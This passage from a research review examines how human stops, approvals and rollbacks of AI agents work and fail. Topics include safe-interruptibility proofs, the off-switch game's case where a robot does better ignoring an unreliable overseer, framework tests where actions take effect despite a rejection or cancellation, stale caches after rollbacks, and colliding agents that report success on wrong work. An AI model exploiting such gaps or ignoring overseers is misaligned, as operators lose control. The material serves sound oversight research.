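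1. Some schedule for $\theta$ rises to 1 while the agents still try every action in every state infinitely often.
2. Given the agents' current tables, the state and the action, the probability of each possible new table is the same for every $\theta$.

For agent $i$ in a group of $m$, the second condition is

$$P(Q^{(i)}_{t+1} \mid Q^{(1)}_t, \ldots, Q^{(m)}_t, s_t, a_t, \theta) = P(Q^{(i)}_{t+1} \mid Q^{(1)}_t, \ldots, Q^{(m)}_t, s_t, a_t)$$

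An agent should learn the same thing from taking a given action in a given state, whether or not people can interrupt the group.

Joint action learners, which observe what every agent did and keep a separate estimate for each combination of actions, can meet both conditions. They need enough exploration and a neutral learning rule, which means that neither the update nor the experience it uses depends on $\theta$ once the state, the joint action and the tables are known. Q-learning is neutral, but ordinary Sarsa is not. The proof works because the outcome depends only on what the agents did, not on whether a person or a policy chose those actions.

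An agent that observes every agent's actions has much more to learn. With four agents and ten possible actions each, it must learn about 10,000 combinations in every state, while an agent that looks only at its own actions has ten. The theorem also protects the agents' estimates, but not necessarily the choices they base on them. If two joint actions are equally good, the agents need some way to agree on one, and a method that predicts what the others will do can reintroduce the effect of interruptions.

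### A counterexample for independent learners

Independent learners keep estimates only for their own actions. Developers often use them because they take less computation to train, or because an agent can't see what the others are doing. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent Q-learners are not dynamically safely interruptible, using a game in which agents $a$ and $b$ each choose 0 or 1. Both earn 1 if their choices match and nothing otherwise. An interruption forces $a$ to play 0 and $b$ to play 1, and someone requests both interruptions at every step.

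An uninterrupted agent picks at random with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise it takes the action with the higher estimate. Suppose $b$ currently prefers 1 and $a$ plays 0. They match only if $b$ escapes the interruption, explores, and happens to pick 0, which has probability

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-\theta)$$

Say $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, $a$'s estimate for playing 0 is 0.5, and each new result gets a weight of 0.1. A match raises the estimate to 0.55 and a mismatch lowers it to 0.45.

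| $\theta$, the chance that an interruption takes effect | Chance that $a$'s estimate rises |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1% |

The state and $a$'s action are the same in every row, but what $a$ is likely to learn depends on how often people interrupt $b$. This breaks the second condition and completes the proof.

If the game continues with $\theta$ at 0.9, the agents also learn to make the wrong choices. Interruptions make $b$ play 1 at least 91% of the time, so $a$ learns that 1 is the better choice. They make $a$ play 0 just as often, so $b$ learns to prefer 0. When the interruptions end, the two agents match in only 18% of steps until they relearn, compared with 82% for two agents that prefer the same action. Joint action learners would have correctly learned that matching gives a reward of 1 and not matching gives 0.

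### Discarding the affected steps

El Mhamdi and colleagues fix the problem by telling every agent at the end of each step whether any agent in the group was interrupted. The agents discard the interrupted steps and learn from the rest. If the learning rule is also neutral and the agents explore enough, independent learners become dynamically safely interruptible. In the example, $a$'s estimate then rises in 10% of the steps it keeps, whatever the value of $\theta$.

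The drawback is lost data. If both interruptions succeed 90% of the time, only 1% of steps remain. If people instead interrupt each of ten agents independently in 5% of steps, about 60% of the data remains.

Discarding steps can also bias what an agent learns. Suppose the bank freezes its ledger whenever a payment bounces, and a debit agent that learns from reward discards those steps. The agent's data would then contain no bounced payments. The 2017 proof rules this out by assuming that interruptions don't depend on the outcome once the state and the actions are known. That assumption is doubtful when people react to something the agents can't observe. If Adam brakes for snow that the cars' sensors don't detect, discarding those steps may leave the cars with data mostly from dry roads.

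### What the theorems leave out

These results protect what agents learn across many interruptions, but they can't be used to determine when a particular interruption is safe. They hold for every interruption policy, including one that stops the credit agent just after the debit. Adam could brake with Bob's car a metre behind him without violating the definition. Harm to a bystander matters only if the designers included it in the reward, and even then the theorems don't limit how much harm an interruption does.

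The proofs for Q-learning, for Sarsa and for groups of agents also assume that there are finitely many states and that the agents can reach each state from any other. This excludes anything irreversible, such as a fatal crash or someone reading an email that a ledger agent sent.

Safe interruptibility can also conflict with leaving shared work in good order. A safely interruptible agent learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it has no reason to prepare for a nightly freeze by finishing a transfer early or putting off a new one. Orseau and Armstrong raise the case of a scheduled interruption, where people would want the agent to prepare its current tasks so that the stop does little damage. They leave this to future work and suggest that it may need a completely different solution.

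### Deep learning and the return of control

Little published work appears to extend these theorems to groups of deep-learning agents or to language models. *Distributional AGI Safety* makes the broader point that most safety methods assume a single AI system. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to future work and warned that a network might overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, could easily be made safely interruptible. Developers commonly use methods of this kind to train language models on reward.

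Later work with a neural network found a different problem, which appears when the agent regains control. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, trained a simulated drone to cross an area with ten other aircraft. Because the drone's sensors show only part of the traffic, its network has a memory that summarises past observations. During an override, a supervisor steers the drone while the memory keeps updating on the results of manoeuvres that the network didn't choose.

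Conrad and colleagues ran each drone flight twice from the same starting conditions, once with an override and once without. In about 15% of pairs, a standard network crashed after regaining control, while the uninterrupted flight did not crash. They excluded crashes during the override or within 1.5 seconds of its end to avoid attributing a supervisor's bad steering to the network. To separate the effect of the network's memory from that of the drone's changed position, they also inserted the memory from an interrupted flight into an uninterrupted one, which alone raised the collision rate by 4.6%.

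Longer overrides did more damage. With one continuous override of two seconds, the interrupted flight failed and the uninterrupted one succeeded in 48% of pairs. With three separate one-second overrides, this happened in about 35% of pairs, even though the overrides lasted longer in total. Erasing the memory when the override ended made collisions more frequent, because the drone also lost useful information. The best remedy was to tell the network when a supervisor had replaced its action and which action the network had proposed. Networks with this information crashed after 4 to 6% of overrides. Their training resembles the 2017 repair in not crediting the network for actions a supervisor chose, but it keeps those steps to train the memory.

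An interruption can therefore keep causing harm after the overseer hands control back, even if it looked harmless when it began. The experiment has only one learning drone, in a two-dimensional simulation. The other aircraft don't learn, so the experiment can't show whether they would adapt to the overrides as Bob's car did.

### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from past stops. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a game that models whether an agent has reason to accept a stop. In it, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

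Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth $100 to the person and a 40% chance of costing her $100. Acting at once is worth $20 on average. Waiting for her decision is worth $60 if she always decides correctly, because she stops every harmful action. If she decides wrongly 40% of the time, waiting is also worth only $20, and if she is any less reliable, the robot does better by ignoring her. So a robot that is uncertain about what the person wants has a reason to accept a stop only if it also expects her to decide well enough. Whether language-model agents obey a halt in practice has to be tested by experiment.

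The game has a single round, so it can't represent a stop that does more harm now than it would four seconds later. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a version in which the person or the AI may have private information, also has one round and assumes that getting the person's feedback has no downside. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the desired behaviour relative to particular circumstances, since a shutdown may call for different behaviour in different cases. For the ledger, the gap between the debit and the credit could be one such circumstance.

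*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the off-switch game to two agents, each of which can act alone or ask a person to choose. When the agents can't get in each other's way, they become more willing to ask as the person becomes more reliable, as in the original game. But when they are unsure whether their interests conflict, under some conditions an agent becomes less willing to ask as the person becomes more reliable, so training the overseer better could make the same agents ask less. Dable-Heath and colleagues also find conditions under which both agents ask, but they leave open whether agents that keep learning would keep meeting those conditions.

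## Tests of pause, cancel and timeout in agent software

Even an agent that always asks for approval and always obeys a stop depends on software to carry out the person's decision. Most developers get that software from an agent framework, a library that supplies the harness and ready-made functions for approval, cancellation and time limits. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested these functions in six open-source frameworks. In all six, some actions took effect even though an operator would have thought she had stopped them.

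### What an operator expects of a stop

Khan sets out four guarantees that an operator would expect for a run, meaning one execution of a task:

- **Approval:** while a run waits for a decision, none of its consequential actions take effect.
- **Rejection:** an action that the person refuses never takes effect.
- **Resumption:** when a run continues after a pause, each action takes effect at most once.
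- **Cancellation and timeout:** once the caller has seen the stop, nothing more from that run takes effect.

An action takes effect at its commit point, so a tool may keep computing during a pause as long as nothing leaves the system.

No framework promises all this in a formal specification. Khan infers it from the functions' names and documentation. LangChain, which makes the LangGraph framework, suggests in its documentation that developers pause before a critical action, such as a database change, and ask a person to approve it. Khan therefore describes the failures as mismatches between expectation and behaviour, and leaves it to the maintainers to say which are bugs.

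Each test is the smallest program that can show one failure. Ordinary functions stand in for the agents' tools and add a line to a log when a real tool would send an email or take a payment. Khan defined what would count as a violation before each run, so the log showed clearly whether one had occurred. He used no language model, because the tests concern how a framework handles a plan, regardless of who or what made it. This makes the results easy to repeat, but they can't show how often a failure occurs in ordinary use.

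### The sibling leak

Frameworks save time by running independent actions in parallel. LangGraph, for example, starts every action that is ready, waits until each has finished or paused, and then begins the next step.

Suppose a bank's agent is about to refund a double charge and email the customer that the money is on its way. Only the refund needs the overseer's approval.

1. The framework starts both actions in the same step, on separate branches.
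2. The refund branch reaches its approval request and pauses.
3. The email branch has nothing to wait for, so it sends the email.
4. The step ends, and the bank's program shows the overseer the request.
5. She refuses the refund, but the customer already has the email.

Khan calls this a sibling leak, because the two branches are siblings within one step. It occurred in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action: LangGraph, LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no approval pause to test. LangGraph.js is a JavaScript port of LangGraph, so the five frameworks represent four independent designs. These designs schedule parallel work in quite different ways, so a single programming mistake is an unlikely cause.

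An overseer can't stop the email by answering faster, because it goes out before the framework returns control to any program that could deliver her answer. Khan also varied the pause between zero and two seconds in LangGraph, and the parallel action took effect in all 100 runs. In the earlier cost model, the harm is complete at second 0, so how long she waits doesn't change it.

To check that he hadn't picked unlucky examples, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph. Each had three to eight nodes, the units of work in a workflow. One node asked for approval, and one to three carried out actions.

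| Where the action stood | Took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| On another branch, in the same step as the request | 577 of 577 |
| On another branch, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
| Dependent on the approval | 0 of 363 |

The last row affects how serious the fault is, because an action that depended on the approval always waited for it. Pausing only the action awaiting approval works when the other actions are unrelated, and a maintainer who thinks a pause should cover no more than that could see nothing wrong in these results. It fails for the email, which is true only if the refund goes ahead. Developers could require approval for every consequential action, since a branch that asks for approval does pause, but the overseer would then have to notice that the requests for the refund and the email belong together.

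The middle row points to a different problem, which Khan doesn't pursue. LangGraph's pause also delays later steps on branches unrelated to the approval request. If a rent debit runs in the same step as a request to approve an unrelated refund, and the rent credit is due in the next step, the debit posts but the landlord doesn't receive the rent until the overseer answers.

### Repeated, orphaned and late actions

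The other failures concern what happens after a person approves, cancels or runs out of time.

| Failure | Occurred in | Did not occur in |
|---|---|---|
| An action repeats when the run resumes | LangGraph, LangGraph.js | LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK |
| An action takes effect after a cancellation | All six, in some configurations | None |
| An action takes effect after a reported timeout | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, Microsoft Agent Framework | LlamaIndex Workflows, OpenAI Agents SDK, CrewAI |

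LangGraph repeats actions because it resumes a paused node by restarting it from the beginning. If a node posts a charge and then requests approval, it posts the charge again once the overseer approves. LangGraph's documentation warns about this, and developers can avoid it by not placing consequential actions before the approval request in the same node. The three frameworks without the fault keep a record of completed work and don't redo it.

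Cancellation failed when a tool ran on a worker thread, a separate strand of execution that the framework could not interrupt. The caller saw that the run had ended, but the tool's action still took effect afterwards. Khan calls these actions orphans. In three of the Python frameworks, he also tried tools that hand control back while they wait, and cancellation worked for those tools. In LangGraph.js, even tools of that kind left orphans. An overseer would therefore need to know how each tool was written, and in which language, to predict what cancelling a run will do.

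The frameworks differed most in how they handled timeouts. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework have no time limit for a whole run in the versions tested, so Khan applied one from outside, as developers commonly do, and actions still took effect after it expired. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline until the action had taken effect, and only then reported the timeout. The OpenAI Agents SDK doesn't allow a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt, which is less convenient but means the developer learns of the problem in advance. If the bank has already tried again when a late action takes effect, the customer may pay twice.

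Khan also ran the tests on Temporal, an engine that companies use for long-running workflows. Temporal records the result of every completed action and reuses it after a restart, so no completed action ran again. But a parallel action still took effect during an approval pause, and actions still took effect after timeouts. Cancellation worked only for tools that regularly reported back while they ran. Khan doesn't count the action during the approval pause as a broken expectation, because Temporal's documentation never implies that waiting in one branch stops the others. But it does mean that moving to a more robust engine would not by itself solve the bank's problem.

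### How often models produce the risky plan

A leak can occur only if a model issues several tool calls in the same turn. Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two read-only ones, and ran each task 100 times per model. GPT-4o issued the consequential call together with at least one read-only call in 14% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. DeepSeek V4-flash never did so in 975 runs.

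The rates behind these averages varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o combined the actions in 75 of 100 runs of a clean-up task and never in a transfer task, where Claude did so in 34 of 100. The rate also varied with the service used to reach the model. Llama 3.3 70B almost never combined actions when Khan reached it through one shared service, but it did so in 8% of the runs he could classify when he used another provider. If a bank measured the rate and then changed suppliers, its measurement might no longer apply.

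Khan then tested live models connected to LangGraph on the three tasks most likely to cause trouble. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs.

| Model | Leaks in 300 runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek (chat model) | 0 |

Every run in which the model combined the actions produced a leak. The models had combined one consequential action with harmless lookups, which do no damage if they run during a pause. Khan's test program instead put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on the other, so the consequential action was always the one that didn't wait. The 215 leaks confirm that such leaks can happen with real models, but they don't estimate how often an ordinary approval request would fail.

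For a more natural workload, Khan used τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations that other researchers wrote. GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns that contained a consequential action also contained a lookup. GPT-4o made two or more changes together, the more dangerous pattern, in nine of its 52 turns with a consequential action, and Claude never did.

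Khan concludes that the fault is severe but mostly dormant, and that it depends more on the task than on any caution in the model. When he gave GPT-4o jobs consisting of two independent changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it made both in one turn in all 500 runs. He chose those jobs for that structure, but in τ-bench the reference solutions for 45 of the 115 retail tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks also need at least two changes. The problem should be far more common at a bank whose agents pair refunds with messages than at one whose agents mainly answer questions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may combine actions more or less often.

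### Replies and fixes from maintainers

Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 user reports of the same kinds of failure. Six concern repeated actions, five concern parallel approval requests and two concern work that continued after a cancellation. None describes an action taking effect while somebody was deciding about it. Khan suggests that people may not notice when this happens, but it may also be rare.

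The general problem was still open in July 2026. A LangGraph maintainer had filed an issue about nodes that have two unanswered approval requests and run again after the person answers only one. The project lists the issue as an enhancement. The maintainers had merged a partial fix for single requests, and in January they closed three related bugs. Khan also reported that a crash at the wrong moment makes LangGraph repeat an action on some computers but not on others. Several developers reproduced this fault, and three proposed fixes were pending. His paper records no reply from any maintainer about the sibling leak.

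The advice available to developers works around the problem. LangChain explains how to match each answer to the right request when several branches pause at once, but this doesn't help with a branch that never requested an answer. The advice in the LangChain forum thread *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow* is that people can't interrupt only part of a run and should use separate runs for tasks they may need to stop separately. Separating the runs protects each one's record, but their agents still act on the same ledger and can overwrite each other's work.

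*Stop Means Stop* is a preprint by one independent researcher, who also wrote the remedy it recommends. He tested one release of each framework, except for LangGraph, where he tested two, so an update could change any of the results. He did not test commercial platforms that run agents on their own servers. The test programs are short and give the same result each time, so developers can repeat them on the versions they use, and it would be wise to do so.

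### A gate outside the framework

Khan argues that a framework with parallel branches has three options. It can make every consequential action in a step wait for the approval, which loses much of the benefit of working in parallel. It can accept the leak. Or it can send each action through a checkpoint that doesn't follow the step's schedule. Developers could build that checkpoint into a framework, but Khan put his, SoundGate, in a separate program so that it works with all six frameworks.

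Every tool has to ask the gate before it acts. It sends the name of the run, a key that identifies the action, such as "refund for order 17", and a note of whether the action needs approval. The gate then checks, in this order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, the gate refuses the action.
2. If the gate has already released the same action, it refuses the repeat.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses again.
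4. If the action needs approval, the gate holds it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise it releases the action.

In the refund example, the bank would mark the email as needing approval too. The framework would still start both branches in the same step, but the email tool would not be released while the overseer decides. An orphaned tool can keep computing after a cancellation, but its request then fails at the first check. The second check depends on the key, because the gate can't recognise a repeat if the software creates a new key for each retry.

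When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with the gate in place, nothing leaked. He also tested the gate on 20 retail episodes from τ-bench, which lasted more than half a minute each. It released all 20 changes the agent submitted and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each. Those changes received instant approval, so the figure excludes the time a person would need to review them. Saving each decision to disk, so that it survives a crash, typically adds several more milliseconds.

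All of this holds only if every action goes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect one tool, that tool bypasses the gate without warning. Khan's stronger setup uses the operating system to block a tool's network access to anything except the gate, so a forgotten tool fails visibly the first time somebody uses it. Files and shared memory need further restrictions. The bank would also have to find every tool that can change something, which in a large codebase is probably more work than installing the gate. If the gate goes down, every consequential action stops, including a credit that would have completed a transfer.

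The gate makes a stop reliable, but the stop can still come at a bad time. If the overseer cancels a run just after the debit, the gate will refuse the credit, leaving the transfer half finished. Without the gate, the credit might have landed as an orphan and completed the transfer. So the bank still needs a way to reach a safe stopping point before it cancels, perhaps by giving each transfer its own run and cancelling only those that have not begun. A time limit on decisions raises the same issue. Khan tested a small program that rejects a held action if nobody answers in time, which is sensible for a suspicious refund but harmful for a credit whose debit has already posted.

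Actions can also go out of date while they wait. Khan's gate delays changes but still lets other agents read the current state, so they may plan around a balance that a pending decision is about to alter. *Faramesh* (2026), a similar design for controlling agents' actions, deals with part of this. After a person approves an action, the system records the approval and checks the action again against its rules and the current state before releasing it, so it could refuse a payment if the account had emptied in the meantime. This helps only if the recorded state includes whatever has changed.

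*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) handles waiting in nearly the opposite way. It saves the proposed action exactly as the agent wrote it, so the person can be sure that what runs is what she approved. The agent carries on with other tasks until she decides, so one risky action can't block a whole session. This reduces the harm of a slow decision when the other tasks are unrelated. When they are related, as with the refund and the email, it deliberately allows what Khan set out to prevent. Software can't choose well between the two policies without knowing which actions depend on each other, and neither source explains how it would find that out.

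### Replacing a running plan

A customer may correct her instructions halfway through a task, or a failed tool may make the rest of a plan useless. Agent software usually aborts the old request and starts a new one. But the old plan may keep producing output for a while, and the new one has to repeat work that was still good.

In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured both problems on vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Across 18 aborted requests, 170 tokens (word fragments) from the old plans still reached the recipients after a replacement had taken over. In another test, a new request waited 3.21 seconds for the server to reach a point where it could stop processing a long text.

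Their system, RETIRE, gives each version of a plan a number, and only the current version may publish output. A replacement happens in five stages:

1. The server makes the new version current, so anything that the old version still produces has no effect.
2. It starts no more work for the old version and brings the rest to a stop at the next safe boundary.
3. It works out which saved results are complete and still valid for the new plan.
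4. It starts the new version from those results.
5. It frees the old version's memory in the background.

Much of the saving comes from the third stage. A model server stores intermediate results for text that a model has already read, in what engineers call the KV cache, so that it need not process the text again. If a coding agent has read a whole repository and the user then changes one instruction, the results for the repository remain useful. Zhang and colleagues compare the two methods like this:

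$$T_{abort} = T_{tail} + T_{full} \qquad T_{versioned} = T_{safe} + T_{align} + T_{suffix}$$

An abort and restart takes the time until the old work ends plus the time to process all of the new text. A replacement takes the time to reach a safe boundary, check the saved results and process only the part that changed. With invented figures, an abort that needs 3 seconds to end and 4 to start again takes 7 seconds in all. A replacement that reaches a boundary in 0.5 seconds, checks in 0.1 and processes a changed quarter of the text in 1 second takes 1.6 seconds. The gain measured in paired tests was smaller, with the first output of the new plan coming a median of 17.1% sooner than after an ordinary abort and restart.

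Kramer and Magee's quiescence lets open transactions finish, whereas RETIRE stops the old work early where it can and discards what remains. RETIRE can do this because a model's half-finished computation changes nothing outside the server, unlike a debit that the ledger has accepted.

*Capability Internet* (2026), a proposed architecture for agents that use services from several providers, extends the idea to outside actions. Before a coordinator gives unfinished work to another provider, it has to confirm that the earlier attempt can have no further effects and account for those it has already had. It may reuse completed results that are still current. Khan's orphans show why the coordinator has to check that the earlier attempt is over rather than assume it. If the credit agent appears to have stopped and the bank asks a replacement to pay the landlord, a late action from the first agent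 pays him twice.

### Rollbacks that restore only part of the state

A person who rejects a plan may want the system to return to its earlier state. Restoring a single checkpoint may not be enough, because even the agent's own state is spread over several places. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists the text the model sees, the full session history, any long-term memory, the files and services the agent works on, and the cache on the model server. Deleting a rejected plan from the model's text leaves the other four unchanged. The agent may have written a file or saved a wrong fact to its memory, and a later session could load that fact and act on it.

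An agent that retries after a rollback may also reuse an approval, if the rollback erased the first use from the history. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want software to count how many times each approval has led to an action, and to keep the count where neither the agent nor a rollback can change it. The second check in Khan's gate has a similar effect, provided the retry uses the same key.

The cache is the least obvious of these places. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, examined sessions in which an application removed a rejected plan from its transcript but the server kept the old cache. The model therefore still used saved results that contained the rejected content. To isolate the cause, they sent identical text with the old cache and with one rebuilt from the corrected transcript. The old cache changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, and the rebuilt one in none.

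Three of the seven models never changed a decision, and susceptibility didn't follow model size. The fault also requires an application that keeps a session's cache after the rollback. Many servers are safe because they look up saved results by the exact text of the new request. An overseer has almost no chance of spotting the fault, because the transcript she reads is correct. Zhang and Yang found the stale cache even after LangGraph's own rollback function had restored the transcript properly. Developers can rebuild the cache, cut it back to the point before the rejected plan or restore an earlier copy. When a commercial provider hides its cache, Shah and Kathrotia suggest sending the whole conversation again in a form that the server can't match to saved results.

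They also propose that each rollback leave a record of which version of the files, transcript, memory and cache it restored, and which outside actions had already taken effect. Somebody can then compare the versions without asking a model to judge. In a test with 120 deliberately faulty runs, keeping such records for every movement of state let software identify the step at fault in 98.3% of cases, compared with 16.7% using only a log of tool calls. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records, so the difference would probably be smaller for faults that nobody had anticipated. The list of completed outside actions is useful to the overseer in any case, because she will have to repair those by hand.

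## Experiments with language-model agents that collide or are interrupted

Agents that share files or accounts can spoil each other's work even if the software holds every action it should and nobody stops anything. Suppose coding agents A and B open the same file. A speeds up one function and saves the file. B, still working from its older copy, fixes a bug in another function and saves, which restores the old version of A's function without an error message. Engineers call this a lost update.

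A stale read can do damage even if no agent overwrites anything. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a shared file and starts writing a program that calls one of its functions, while a second agent renames that function. Both agents do their jobs correctly, but the finished program calls a function that no longer exists.

Messages can also become outdated before an agent acts on them. In another of their examples, one agent sends a plan, a second sends a correction, and a third starts on the original plan before reading the correction. A human correction could fail in the same way. If the bank's overseer announces that a fee no longer applies, an agent that has already read the old fee list may keep charging the fee while the others stop.

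### How thinking time widens the window

Data that an agent has read goes stale if the source changes before the agent acts on it. That gap is often a few milliseconds in ordinary software, but it may last seconds or minutes while a language model generates its reasoning.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that other agents change a file at random moments, once every ten minutes on average. A program that reads the file and writes its result a hundredth of a second later has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of working from an old version. For an agent that thinks for two minutes between reading and writing, the chance is 18%. Agents also tend to read many files before they start. If this one has read ten such files, the chance that at least one has changed is 86%. Many of those changes won't affect its task, but somebody has to check which ones do.

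Yang and colleagues argue that many failures researchers blame on poor communication between agents are failures of concurrency control, the methods databases use to keep simultaneous changes from interfering with each other. They cite the benchmark Silo-Bench, where agents submitted an answer too early in 37.2% of failures and didn't reach agreement in another 29.9%. They attribute the early answers to missing synchronisation and the disagreements to conflicting states, but they didn't test this by rerunning the tasks with better concurrency control. An agent may also submit early because it misjudges what the task requires, which concurrency control wouldn't fix.

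### A collision on a live cluster

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded a stale read on a small computer cluster running Kubernetes, software that starts and manages programs across machines. A faulty update had left three services on a bad version. A repair agent had to find and restore every affected service. A release agent had to create a trial copy of one of them, geo, using whatever version geo was running. The copy would later receive a small share of real traffic.

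| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Start | The repair agent lists the services and finds three on the bad version |
| 4.5 seconds | The release agent reads geo's version, which is still the bad one |
| 6.1 seconds | The release agent creates the trial copy on the bad version |
| 8.2 seconds | The repair agent restores the three services |

Both agents reported success, but the trial copy was still on the bad version. It would have ended up on the correct version if the agents had worked one after the other, in either order. The repair agent saw the new copy in its final check but judged it outside the job. An overseer who read either agent's record would probably have found nothing to correct, and no alarm would have gone off until real traffic reached the copy.

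For their main experiment, Lyu and colleagues took ten tasks from two existing benchmarks and for each one wrote a second task that would collide with it. They ran every pair ten times under each of five methods, using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. They used taking turns as the standard for comparison.

| Method | Speed compared with taking turns | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times as fast | Only 13% of runs ended correctly |
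| Locks | 1.04 times as fast | Agents blocked each other 0.81 times per run |
| Abort and retry | 0.93 times as fast | Agents started again 0.95 times per run and used 1.83 times the tokens |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times as fast | Correctness came within 5% of taking turns |

With locks, an agent reserves whatever it reads or writes until its task is finished. Both agents read widely at the start, so each soon needed something the other had reserved, and the software had to restart one of them. Abort and retry lets agents work freely but makes an agent start again if something it read has changed. Restarting wastes little in a database, where the work may have taken a few milliseconds, but here it discarded long stretches of model output.

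CoAgent makes use of the fact that a language model can judge whether a change matters to its task:

1. Before the agents start, the software ranks them. The final result must match what they would have produced by working in that order.
2. Agents change the live system directly, but each tool first saves what it would need to reverse the change.
3. If a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked one has read, the software notifies the lower-ranked agent. That agent decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part of its work.
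4. If two changes arrive in the wrong order, the software reverses them and applies them again in the right order.
5. An action that nobody can reverse, such as a payment or an email, waits until every higher-ranked agent has finished.

In the cluster example, the release agent learned that geo had changed and moved the trial copy to the right version. It finished the repair 6.4 seconds after the change, while aborting and redoing the task took about 29 seconds. The whole job took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when agents took turns.

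The 13% figure is little guide to how often agents collide in ordinary use, because Lyu and colleagues built every pair to collide. CoAgent also depends on the model's judgement. In five of 100 runs, an agent received the notice but misjudged whether it mattered. An overseer who sends a correction to several agents would run a similar risk, since an agent could receive it and wrongly decide that it doesn't apply.

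### Checking versions before each write

A simpler method is to number each version of a shared item and reject a write if the agent has read something that has since changed. In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) built a server that does this for shared text. It logs what each agent fetches, so the agents don't have to report what they have read.

In one experiment, four agents running GPT-4o-mini planned a data pipeline, a chain of programs that collects, converts, stores and monitors data. Each agent planned one part and read the others' plans. In the 40 runs without the check, agents based 590 of 639 accepted writes (92%) on out-of-date information, compared with 0 of 638 in the 40 runs with it. The 92% is more informative than the zero, which mainly confirms that the software works, because the check rejects exactly the writes that Khan counted as stale.

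Stale information didn't always lead to bad work, however. In 600 other runs where each agent had its own item to write, a language model acting as judge rated every result coherent, whether or not the agents had read old versions. In 180 runs where all the agents wrote to one item, the check raised the share of results in which the judge found contradictions from 85.6% to 100%. Without the check, later writes erased earlier ones, which left less text to contradict. So a monitor's count of stale reads is a poor estimate of the harm caused by delay. An overseer would have to know which stale reads changed what an agent did.

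An agent's memory makes this harder to monitor. In one coding workload, agents relied on many items they had not fetched in the same step (73.9%), typically because they remembered them from earlier. S-Bus catches most of these cases by keeping a log of earlier fetches, but the record of what an agent read could expire during a long pause, though Khan didn't test this.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies version checks to coding agents. In its system, STORM, a manager agent divides a job among several engineer agents that work in the same folder. When STORM rejects an engineer's write, it shows that engineer what has changed and briefly reserves the file for them, so that two engineers can't keep invalidating each other's work.

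The experiment compared STORM with a common alternative in which each engineer gets a separate copy of the code and the manager merges the copies afterwards. The agents had to rebuild the missing code of 16 Python libraries, with the tests left intact. The table gives the average share of tests passed per library.

| Model | One agent | Four engineers with separate copies | Up to four engineers with STORM |
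|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

STORM did better than separate copies with every model, but a single agent did better than STORM with two of the three. When every test counts equally, which gives large libraries more weight, STORM came first with all three models. With Sonnet, STORM's lead over separate copies was largest on libraries whose parts depended heavily on each other, where it reached 34.6 percentage points.

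Version checks account for only part of STORM's lead over separate copies. STORM also tells engineers to leave a one-line comment above each edit saying what it is for. Without these comments, Sonnet's average fell from 82.5% to 70.9%, which removed more than half of the lead. With all tests counted equally, almost all of it disappeared. Knowing what the other agents intended seems to have helped more than knowing that their files had changed. The comments may also be useful when somebody stops an agent, because they would show the overseer what each finished edit was meant to do.

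A current version number doesn't guarantee that two edits fit together. In nearly all of its failed runs, STORM had accepted changes to the same file from more than one task. STORM also checks only writes made through its own editor, so it misses changes an agent makes with a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

### What a human stop would leave behind

None of these experiments included a person who stopped an agent, so the comparison below is an inference from how each method works. Suppose an agent is renaming a function that appears in five files, and the overseer stops it after it has changed three of them.

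| Method | State of the shared code after the stop | What the overseer has to deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take turns | Three files use the new name and two the old | She must finish or undo the rename before the next agent starts |
| Each agent has its own files | The same, if all five files belong to the stopped agent | Other agents may already have read either name |
| Separate copies, merged later | Unchanged, if the merge has not begun | She can discard the stopped agent's copy |
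| Version checks at each write | Three files use the new name and two the old | Other agents may have built on any of the three changed files |

When agents take turns, only one task is unfinished at a time and no two agents act at once. Taking turns is slower, and the delay grows with the number of agents. In Khan's speed test, 16 agents took 5.5 seconds in parallel and 99 seconds taking turns.

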